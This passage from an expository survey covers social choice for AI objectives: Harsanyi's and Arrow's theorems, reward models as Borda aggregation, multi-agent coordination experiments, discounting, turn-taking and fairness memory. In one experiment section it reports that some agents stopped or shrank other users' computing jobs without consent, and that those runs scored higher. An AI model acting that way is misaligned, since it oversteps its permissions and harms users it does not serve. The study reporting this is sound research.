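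The earlier coin toss shows why. It gives either the farmers 10 and the fishery 0 or the reverse, so each side gets 5 on average. If the scores are expected utilities, the toss is exactly as good for each side as a policy that gives both 5 for certain, so by the third premise it is exactly as good overall. Ranking by the sum gives the same result, since the sum is 10 in every case. But the product is 25 for the certain policy and 0 however the coin lands, so anyone who wants to maximise the expected product has to reject the third premise.

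*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to AI objectives with a weaker third premise, requiring only that options equally good for everyone be equally good overall. The weights can then be negative, so the system could oppose a sociopath's wish when nobody else cares either way. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pitis proves that differing discount factors cause a further problem.

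Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from one kidney. If giving it to either is equally good overall, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient, yet the toss seems fairer. A defender can reply that being denied a fair chance is a harm, so the description of the outcome should include it. This rescues the premise, but if defenders can redescribe the outcome in every awkward case, the premise no longer rules out much.

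Another objection is that the sum doesn't reflect how utility is distributed. Utilities of 10, 8 and 1 rank above 6, 5 and 4 because their total is higher, even though they leave the fishery with almost nothing. Including diminishing returns in the utilities partly answers this, because a crew's first tonne of fish matters more to it than its hundredth. But that won't satisfy someone who thinks a gain in well-being itself matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off.

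Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's numbers measure well-being. Under his theorem, the fishery's score of 3 for C means that C is exactly as good for the crews as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of B (4) and a one-third chance of A (1). Sen and Weymark saw no reason why numbers derived from gambles should also show how much better off people are. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" probably had no exact scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing settled whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this, so on Greaves's account the dispute is largely about what "well-being" means.

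Greaves accepts a different criticism, that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utilities come from a separate ranking of gambles, so they have no common unit, and the fishery's tripled scores would represent its ranking as well as the original scores do. Equal weights are meaningful only if we can compare utilities between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we can, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If that increase were the common unit, someone who noticed finer differences would count for more, which many people would reject.

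Harsanyi also argued for the sum by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. An observer who might turn out to be a farmer, a townsperson or a fisher would choose the highest average, which is A's. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would guard against the worst position, which leads to B. The choice between these rules then depends on how cautious the observer should be.

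### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Asking the parties only to rank the plans would avoid the need to compare benefits. Suppose the farmers rank three new plans X, Y, Z, the town ranks them Y, Z, X, and the fishery ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three parties prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority vote gives no best plan.

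Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't limited to majority vote. With more than two options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five of these conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto:* if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
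4. *Non-dictatorship:* there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

One way out is to give up the first condition when people's preferences have enough in common. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority vote then always gives a ranking, and the median voter's favourite wins. The valley's original policies fit this pattern. In the order A, C, B, each policy leaves more for the fishery than the one before, and nobody ranks C last. The vote therefore produced a clear winner, but that policy gave the crews a benefit of only 1.

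Another way out is to give up the fifth condition. The *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. If the crews move B from first place to second, C rises to 4 and ties with A, though nobody has changed their mind about A and C. The crews could therefore gain by lying about B. Other rules drop this condition too, and their results often differ. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three established voting methods each produce a different winner.

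Asking people for more than a ranking also helps. If they grade each option, say from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good"; when their standards may differ widely, an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies. Sen found that numerical utilities don't help either unless they can be compared between people. A valley that switched to rankings to avoid such comparisons may therefore still have to make them.

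### How training on ratings combines people

AI developers already combine people's rankings, often without choosing a rule for it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. They choose the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how often raters prefer the first:

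$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random error around one true score. If raters actually want different things, fitting the scores also determines which preferences prevail.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a score for each answer that can vary freely, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is equivalent to ranking them by their average win rate against other answers. The best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with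 the majority's choice before training. The ranking then follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority.

Under the Borda count, adding near-copies of an option can make it win. Suppose the valley's planners add two slightly worse versions of C, and everyone ranks them directly below C. With five options, first place is worth 4 points, so A gets 8 and C now wins with 9. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so how often an idea appears in the training comparisons can affect its score. A remedy in the survey gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

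A real reward model can't set each score independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. As a result, it can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof covers a simple class of reward models and shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. If raters always mark the option they prefer, tripling the fishery's stakes changes none of their answers, even though it changes the option with the highest total from A to C. Halpern and colleagues measure how much welfare this can lose by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare that the trained policy delivers. For standard training without the penalty for changing behaviour, this ratio grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is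 how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. More reliable raters make the problem worse because their choices contain fewer clues to intensity. Someone who wavers between two answers probably cares little which is chosen, while someone who always picks the same one may care a little or a lot.

With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a ratio better than about $\eta/2$. *Maximal lotteries* achieve about that ratio. They choose an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture would beat the lottery more often than it lost to it. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, each plan gets a one-third chance. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains language models toward such a lottery. But a maximal lottery doesn't protect a minority that always loses. In the valley, A beats both other policies, so the lottery would always choose A.

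Developers who want to favour broad benefits need more than one comparison from each rater. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's values together favours the first answer. One comparison per person can't reveal this difference, but under mild conditions two provide enough information to optimise any of these welfare rules.

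Conitzer and colleagues propose making the choice of aggregation rule explicit. Several people would rank the same answers, and developers would combine the rankings before training, using a rule they had deliberately chosen. Alternatively, a model could predict how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, and a chosen formula could combine the predictions. Conitzer and colleagues don't specify which rule is right, but either proposal would give people something specific to argue about. A 2025 method by four of the survey's authors instead preserves disagreement by training a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. This lets a chatbot offer several answers, but it doesn't settle how much water to release from the reservoir, where only one amount can be chosen.

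### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a society needs a shared objective. They argue that people live together despite lasting disagreement because they have ways to resolve conflicts, and that aiming for alignment may mean one group imposing its values on others. The valley could apply this idea by giving the farmers, the town and the fishery an AI agent each and letting the agents negotiate.

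In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well separate agents do in 77 scenarios they built, where several users compete for a shared resource. They compared three arrangements: a single coordinator for all users, a separate agent for each user where the agents could exchange messages, and separate agents that couldn't. They normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

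| Task | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The separate agents in the table could exchange messages. Without messages, agents sharing the computing budget managed only 7% and 2%. In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

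Some of the causes had little to do with conflicting interests. In the meal and trip task, an agent could place the order before reading its messages. The request reached the ordering agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

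Other problems arose because nobody took charge. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score was the total value of finished jobs. A rule that gave priority to the worst-off user might have ranked the runs differently.

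Better procedures closed much of the gap. In the clinic, firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, above its coordinator. Only the team received those instructions, so a coordinator with the same ones might have improved too. For the code merges, a lead agent, a shared priority order and a decision to drop the last item brought teams of both models to 97%, though with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, as long as every agent knew the order. This is some evidence that separate parties can manage without a single agent in charge, although the priority order came from the release manager, who had already decided whose work mattered most.

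## Combining interests over time: patience, turn-taking and memory

A vote or a sum combines interests at a single moment. A program that runs a reservoir for decades can instead take turns, favouring the farmers one year and the fishery the next. The long timescale also creates a new kind of conflict, because some people can wait longer for their benefits than others. In both cases, the present state of the valley is usually not enough to decide what to do next, so the objective needs to include some record of the past.

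### Play today, work tomorrow

Pitis illustrates the conflict over patience with an agent that has two aims, work and play, and spends each day on one of them. A day of play is worth 0.5. Its discount factor is also 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about playing now. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, since work pays off later anyway and tomorrow's is nearly as good as today's. Adding up the discounted benefits gives four possible plans these values:

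| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice with the same numbers, so the best plan will again be to play for one day and then work. The agent therefore ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

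The decision about a second day of play changes overnight because delay reduces the value of play more than the value of work. Valued on the second day, the play is worth 0.5 and the lost work 0.3, a net gain of 0.2. Valued a day earlier, the same play is worth 0.25 and the same lost work 0.27, a net loss of 0.02.

The best plan also requires memory. The agent's state is the same every day, so a policy based only on the present state must play every day, work every day, or choose between them with the same probabilities each day. To play exactly once, the agent needs a record of whether it has already played.

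The same could happen in the valley. Suppose the farmers have debts due this autumn, and the crews hope to pass their boats on to their children. A program that adds up their discounted benefits might, every spring, schedule one last generous year for the farmers and restoration of the river's flow for the year after.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

A cleverer formula for combining the aims won't remove the difficulty. Pitis proves that no method can meet all of these conditions:

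1. *Rationality:* each party's ranking of uncertain prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the combined ranking.
2. *Dynamic consistency:* if two plans begin with the same action, taking that action doesn't change which plan ranks higher.
3. *Pareto indifference:* if two prospects are equally good for every party, they are equally good overall.
4. *Unrestricted domain:* as in Arrow's theorem, the parties may have any preferences, here including different discount factors.
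5. *Sensitivity:* each party's preferences can make a difference to the combined ranking.

The theorem also assumes that the ranking depends only on the present state and what may follow, and that there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Take two plans that begin with the same action. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the advantage of the first plan over the second for each party, measured after that action. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined advantage is then $w_1D_1 + w_2D_2$. Before the action, each party discounts its advantage by its own factor. Dynamic consistency requires the earlier total to be a fixed multiple $\gamma$ of the later one:

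$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If the first party finds the two plans equally good, $D_1$ is zero and $\gamma$ must equal $\gamma_2$. If the second party finds them equally good, $\gamma$ must equal $\gamma_1$. Both can hold only if the parties are equally patient, but the fourth condition allows their patience to differ.

Giving up rationality does solve the problem, at least for prizes that arrive on uncertain dates. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that if a group must follow expected discounted utility and respect unanimous preferences, one member's patience has to determine all of the group's choices. The group can avoid this by finding the certain date that each member would consider as good as the uncertain one, then averaging those dates, but its choices will then violate independence.

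Weakening the Pareto condition also works. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) requires the group to respect unanimity only when people compare single rewards on single dates. Together with time consistency and a condition like Arrow's fifth, this leads to one shared discount factor, the geometric mean of the members' own. If two members have factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the group's is about 0.67. But the group may then reject a plan that everyone wants. Suppose a plan gains 48 now, loses 140 next year and gains 100 the year after. It is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to the first member and 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to the second. At the group's discount factor it is worth about −0.9, so the group rejects it.

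The theorem doesn't apply if everyone discounts at the same rate. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that a program could apply to all parties. Using one would override what people say about how long they can wait. Dropping sensitivity would let the program ignore one party altogether, and dropping dynamic consistency brings back the agent that never starts work, unless something binds it to its plan. Pitis instead gives up the remaining assumption, that history doesn't matter.

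### Letting the weights change

Economists had found a similar conflict earlier. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple called Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can both receive a benefit of 10 today or 15 tomorrow. Their discounted values add up to 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15.

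This pattern is called *present bias*, and any weighted sum across people who differ only in patience produces it. Impatient members discount distant benefits fastest, so they have less influence on choices about the distant future, and the group looks more patient about those choices. If a population's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit $t$ years away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value. The first year of delay halves that value, but the second only reduces it from a half to a third.

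The main theorem in *Collective Dynamic Choice* is that any smooth formula for the group's preferences that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow a single member, even if the formula isn't a weighted sum. Voting doesn't solve this, because majority preferences between streams of benefits can cycle, as they did with plans X, Y and Z.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this argument conflates three properties. *Time consistency* means people don't overturn their plans as time passes. *Time invariance* means the group ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. *Stationarity* means adding the same year to the start of two futures never changes which one the group prefers. Any two of these imply the third. A group whose members differ in patience can't satisfy stationarity without a dictator, so it must give up either time consistency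 or time invariance, and Jackson and Yariv had assumed time invariance. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) adds that Jackson and Yariv also held the members' weights constant and took the shared stream of benefits as given, which leaves out the main tools for settling conflicts over time.

The distinction also matters for interpreting Jackson and Yariv's experiment, which asked people to choose payments on behalf of others who discounted at different rates. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the study's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, nobody asked the participants to choose again when the later date arrived. The experiment therefore shows that their choices violated stationarity, but it does not show whether they would have abandoned their plans.

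Once the group's ranking may change with the date, there is a simple way to keep it consistent. Both Millner and Heal and Pitis arrive at the same rule, which multiplies each party's weight by its own discount factor at every step:

$$w_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, w_i(t)$$

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can all be rescaled together. In the example, work and play both start with a weight of 1. After one day, play's weight is 0.5 and work's is 0.9. Another day of play would now gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works instead. After three days the weights are 0.125 and 0.729, and the case for working is much stronger.

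The program needs to store only one extra number for each party. Adding those numbers to the state makes standard learning methods work again, much as counting the orders already on their way solved the pond operator's problem.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, measured what a program loses without such a memory. In their example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they expand it, each would pay $1 million and earn nothing, and from then on each would earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3, so she wants to expand at once. Bob's is 1/3, so he would rather never expand.

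| Policy | Combined discounted value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Expand at once | 13.00 |
| Never expand | 13.50 |
| Expand each year with probability 1/4 | 13.67 |
| Wait one year, then expand | 14.00 |
| Wait two years, then expand | 14.11 |
| Wait three years, then expand | 14.00 |

The first three policies need no memory, and all of them do worse than waiting two years. Ruling out memory also doesn't make the problem easier to solve. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If policies can count the years, a program can find the best one quickly, as long as no two discount factors are almost identical.

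### The first year's hold on later ones

The drawback of consistency is that the weights on the first date determine those on every later date, so whoever sets the first weights decides for everyone afterwards. In practice, this *first-period dictatorship* favours the patient. After ten days in the work-and-play example, work has 357 times the weight of play. The method in Bahmani and colleagues also favours the patient. To plan for the distant future, it keeps only the actions that are best for the most patient party, and uses the next most patient party's interests only to break ties. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob gets a two-year delay, after which Alice permanently gets the hotel she wants.

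Whether it is fair to change people's weights over time depends partly on whether the same people are still there. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada is impatient and spends her share, while Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a planner who still gives the sisters equal weights transfers some of Bertha's savings to Ada, because the planner considers only the future. Millner and Heal think most people would find that unfair, and changing the weights would prevent it.

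Millner and Heal contrast this with a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at each date will probably decide how much to extract based on their own views about the future, whatever an earlier generation planned. Millner and Heal are describing what people do, without claiming that it is right. The valley will start out like the twins and become more like the oil country. Holding today's farmers to a bargain they made five years ago seems reasonable, but in fifty years hardly anyone who made it will be alive.

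Giving every future generation its own say doesn't fully solve this. If the weights of infinitely many generations add up to a finite total, some finite number of early generations must hold nearly all of it. Pitis points out that when benefits are bounded, those generations in effect decide everything. Treating all generations exactly equally isn't possible either, because it conflicts with accepting every change that helps someone and harms nobody.

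Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, which lets the old weights fade:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\,y_i + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $y_i$ is party $i$'s current weight, $w_i$ is the weight it would get if the program started afresh today, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the combined objective. With $\eta = 1$, the program keeps the first day's plan forever, and with $\eta = 0$, it plans each day without regard to the past. Pitis tried values in between on a version of the example in which tastes change. Over the first ten days, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play.

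| $\eta$ | Best plan | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Play 5 days, then every 10th day | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Play 5 days, then every 10th day | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play 3 days, then every 10th day | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work 14 days, then play every 10th day | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work 23 days, then play every 10th day | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work 50 days, then play every 10th day | 3.198 |
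| 1.00 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.9, the first day's planner keeps 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still gets to play occasionally from the third week on. The first planner discounts the distant future, so it loses little by giving up control of it. A simpler scheme that resets the weights every $N$ steps does worse here because the original agent would go back to playing at every reset.

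This is a single small example, and somebody still has to choose $\eta$. Pitis also leaves the choice of $\gamma$ open and warns that it is a question of values, so a setting that seems to work isn't justified by that alone.

Fading weights also require new information about what people want. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way for developers to get it without fully retraining a model. A jury of reward models ranks the possible decisions, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers periodically ask new participants a small, carefully chosen subset of the original questions and use their answers to update the jury. The test of success may also need updating. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a scoring guide that reflects the range of views in one group of evaluators may not do so for another.

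### Taking turns

Even when all parties are equally patient, treating them fairly can require a record of the past. If the fishery lost out last year, that is a reason to favour it this year, even if the reservoir and the fish stock are the same as they would have been otherwise.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, call this approach *temporal pluralism*. A system may be unable to satisfy everyone with one decision, but it can reflect different stakeholders' values at different times. To score how well it does so, they use three components:

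- A *status function* takes the whole history and returns a number for how well each stakeholder has done so far.
- A *filter function* selects the moments at which to check these numbers.
- An *extended aggregation function* turns all the checks into a single score.

Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The status function counts how often each friend has been to a favourite type of restaurant. The filter checks the counts after every ten dinners, and the aggregation function multiplies them together, as Nash welfare does.

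Suppose there are only two friends and twenty dinners. If the assistant alternates between their favourites, the counts are 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, so the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If it books one friend's favourite for the first ten dinners and the other's for the next ten, the counts at the first check are 10 and 0, so the score is zero.

A *long-term* evaluation, which uses only the final counts, would rate the two plans equally. A *periodic* evaluation, made at regular intervals, would rate them differently. An *anytime* evaluation, made after every decision, can be too strict. After the first dinner, one friend has had no turn, so the product is zero whatever the assistant does.

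Whether an allocation looks fair can depend on when it is checked. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) consider 80,000 doses of vaccine sent to two countries in four monthly shipments. One plan sends the first two shipments to country A and the last two to country B. The other divides every shipment equally. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, people in country B wait two months for any protection. COVAX, the international programme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

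### Votes that count past losses

Majority voting gave the valley policy A, which the crews liked least. If the farmers and the town always vote together, the crews will lose every year. Under *perpetual voting*, a family of voting rules that Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, people say before each decision which options they approve of. The rule then picks a winner using these approvals and the record of who has lost before.

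*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a type of rule in which each voter's weight depends on how often they have lost. Suppose a voter's weight is one plus their number of past losses, and ties go to the side with more voters. The farmers and the town always want more irrigation, and the fishery always wants more river flow.

| Decision | Weight for irrigation | Weight for river flow | Winner |
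|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Irrigation |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Irrigation |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | River flow |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Irrigation |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Irrigation |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | River flow |

The fishery has one vote in three and wins one decision in three. A voting rule satisfies *simple proportionality* if it matches each group's share of wins to its share of votes in this way when preferences never change and everyone approves of just one option. Researchers also study *dry spells*, the number of times in a row someone can lose, and whether a decision that pleases everybody leaves the other results unchanged, as it should. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) links these rules to the much older problem of apportionment, and one of them to a method of Frege's. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) states the general aim as giving any α% of the voters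 control over α% of the decisions.

People don't have to cast every vote themselves. *Proportional Aggregation* cites prototype systems that predict people's preferences and vote on their behalf on kidney exchanges and the allocation of donated food. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses artificial delegates to address the unfairness that arises when some voters don't take part.

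These rules treat decisions as separate, but the valley's decisions affect one another. A fishery that gets enough water only one spring in three may not survive until its next turn. Klassen and colleagues recognise that a system may have to plan ahead so it can satisfy different stakeholders later. For the valley, this could mean guaranteeing the river a minimum flow every year and taking turns with the rest of the water.

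### What the program has to store

A program that learns to take turns needs a suitable memory. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track the status function, which describes how everyone is doing, only if the function has finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine can work out the current one. A running total with no upper limit doesn't meet these conditions, although a program with a known lifespan can store a running total in practice.

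They compared several kinds of memory in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop baked one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers was at the counter 80% of the time. The program chose who got each doughnut, which was wasted if that customer was absent. Its reward rose with the product of everyone's totals (each plus one). Some versions stored the totals, some stored only each customer's lead over the one with the fewest doughnuts, and one used a neural network that learned to summarize the past.

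The best results came from a method called FairQCM, which creates several training examples from each experience. After the program serves a customer, FairQCM also calculates what the reward would have been if the totals in memory had been different. This is valid because the totals affect how fair a decision is but not which customers arrive. The network with its own summary also did fairly well, and it learned to stop wasting doughnuts sooner.

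FairQCM also did best in a lending simulation with four applicants in two groups. Members of one group started with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and members of the other with 90%. The program had to give the two groups similar numbers of loans while making a profit of at least 10%, and every method met the profit target. But the fairness score counted loans and didn't measure their effect on borrowers. Each default lowered the borrower's credit score, so a group could receive its full share of loans and still end up worse off.

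Complete records become harder to learn from as they grow. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained a program to share two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently got more out of them than the rest. With a complete record of past benefits, the program learned to share fairly over runs of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it did no better than a program with no memory at all. A record that faded worked at every length:

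$$Z_t = \gamma_p\, Z_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is a recipient's latest benefit, $Z_t$ is the record, and $\gamma_p$ is the fraction of the old record that survives each step. If no single benefit exceeds $u_{\max}$, the record can't exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the program runs. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, a past benefit loses half its influence in about 7 steps, and with 0.99 in about 69. In the experiment, the longer memory worked well for both fairness measures, maximin and Nash welfare. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test a record of the gaps between recipients' totals. Such a record would stay small as long as the totals stayed close, so forgetting may not be the only way to limit the record's growth.

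Forgetting also changes who is owed what. In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice receives everything for ten rounds because she is the only one there, and then Bob joins. A program with a complete record would favour Bob until he caught up, which seems hard on Alice. A fading record would favour him less, but it would also reduce what people are genuinely owed. If the valley's record faded by a factor of 0.9 a year, the loss of a season's catch would count for only 12% of its original weight after twenty years. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people forgive old wrongs more readily, which makes fading realistic but doesn't show that the crews ought to accept it.

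Any such record must also be kept up to date after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026) explain why with a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In the first step, one of two parties, chosen at random, receives a reward of 4 and the other receives nothing. In the second, the program can give a reward of 4 to either party. If it has a record of who received the first reward, it gives the second to the other party, and the worse-off party always ends with 4. Without that record, it chooses the right party half the time, and the worse-off party ends with 2 on average.

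An estimate learned in training doesn't help, because the average first reward is 2 for each party regardless of who was lucky this time. If the designers know that nobody will measure the rewards later, they should train the program under that limitation. It might then choose a different plan, such as one that gives each party 3 for certain. The valley can take turns based on the catch only if somebody keeps measuring the catch for as long as the program runs.

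## When stakeholders disagree about how the system works

Stakeholders can measure the catch and still disagree about why it changed. If it falls, the crews may blame low flow in the river, while the farmers blame the crews for taking too many adult fish. Both sides may want the fishery to survive, and they may even agree on how much wheat a tonne of fish is worth. But planning with one side's model of the causes favors that side before any aggregation rule applies.

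A conflict is over values rather than causes if it would persist even after everyone accepted the same forecast. *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes a wildfire simulator in which the recommended policy is to put out every fire when the objective reflects homeowners' interests, and to let every fire burn when it reflects naturalists' interests. The simulator is the same in both cases, so this conflict is over values.

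Few people would dispute the goal of one widely used US healthcare tool, which was to give extra help to patients with complex needs. But *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) explains that the tool's designers assumed sicker patients had spent more on care. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the tool tended to underestimate how ill they were.

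When stakeholders hold rival theories of how the system works, a program can let them bet on which is right, or its designers can help them build a shared model.

### Settling the disagreement as a bet

Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what changes when they disagree. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

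An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to the split, although one of them will get nothing.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice has a share $r$ of the total weight, giving her everything scores $30r$, giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting the cake scores 20. Alice can get the whole cake only if $r$ is at least two-thirds, and Bob can get it only if $r$ is at most one-third, so no fixed $r$ allows both.

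The weights therefore have to depend on what the robot sees. Because it can toss a coin between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expected benefits:

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

Here $U_i$ is party $i$'s benefit, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average that uses party $i$'s own beliefs. Each average splits into one term for each thing the robot might observe:

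$$\mathbb{E}_i[U_i] = \sum_o P_i(o)\;\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid o, a_o]$$

$P_i(o)$ is the probability that party $i$ gave to observation $o$, and $a_o$ is what the robot does after seeing it. The robot can choose each $a_o$ separately, so after seeing $o$ it should pick the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\;\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o)\;\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o, a]$$

Each party's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 1, the robot's options score as follows:

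| Cake | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

When the robot makes a series of decisions, the same step repeats after every observation:

$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t)\;P_i(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far. The rule for parties with unequal patience had the same form, with a discount factor in place of the probability. If the parties share the same beliefs, their weights shrink by the same factor and the ratio between them never changes, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights again.

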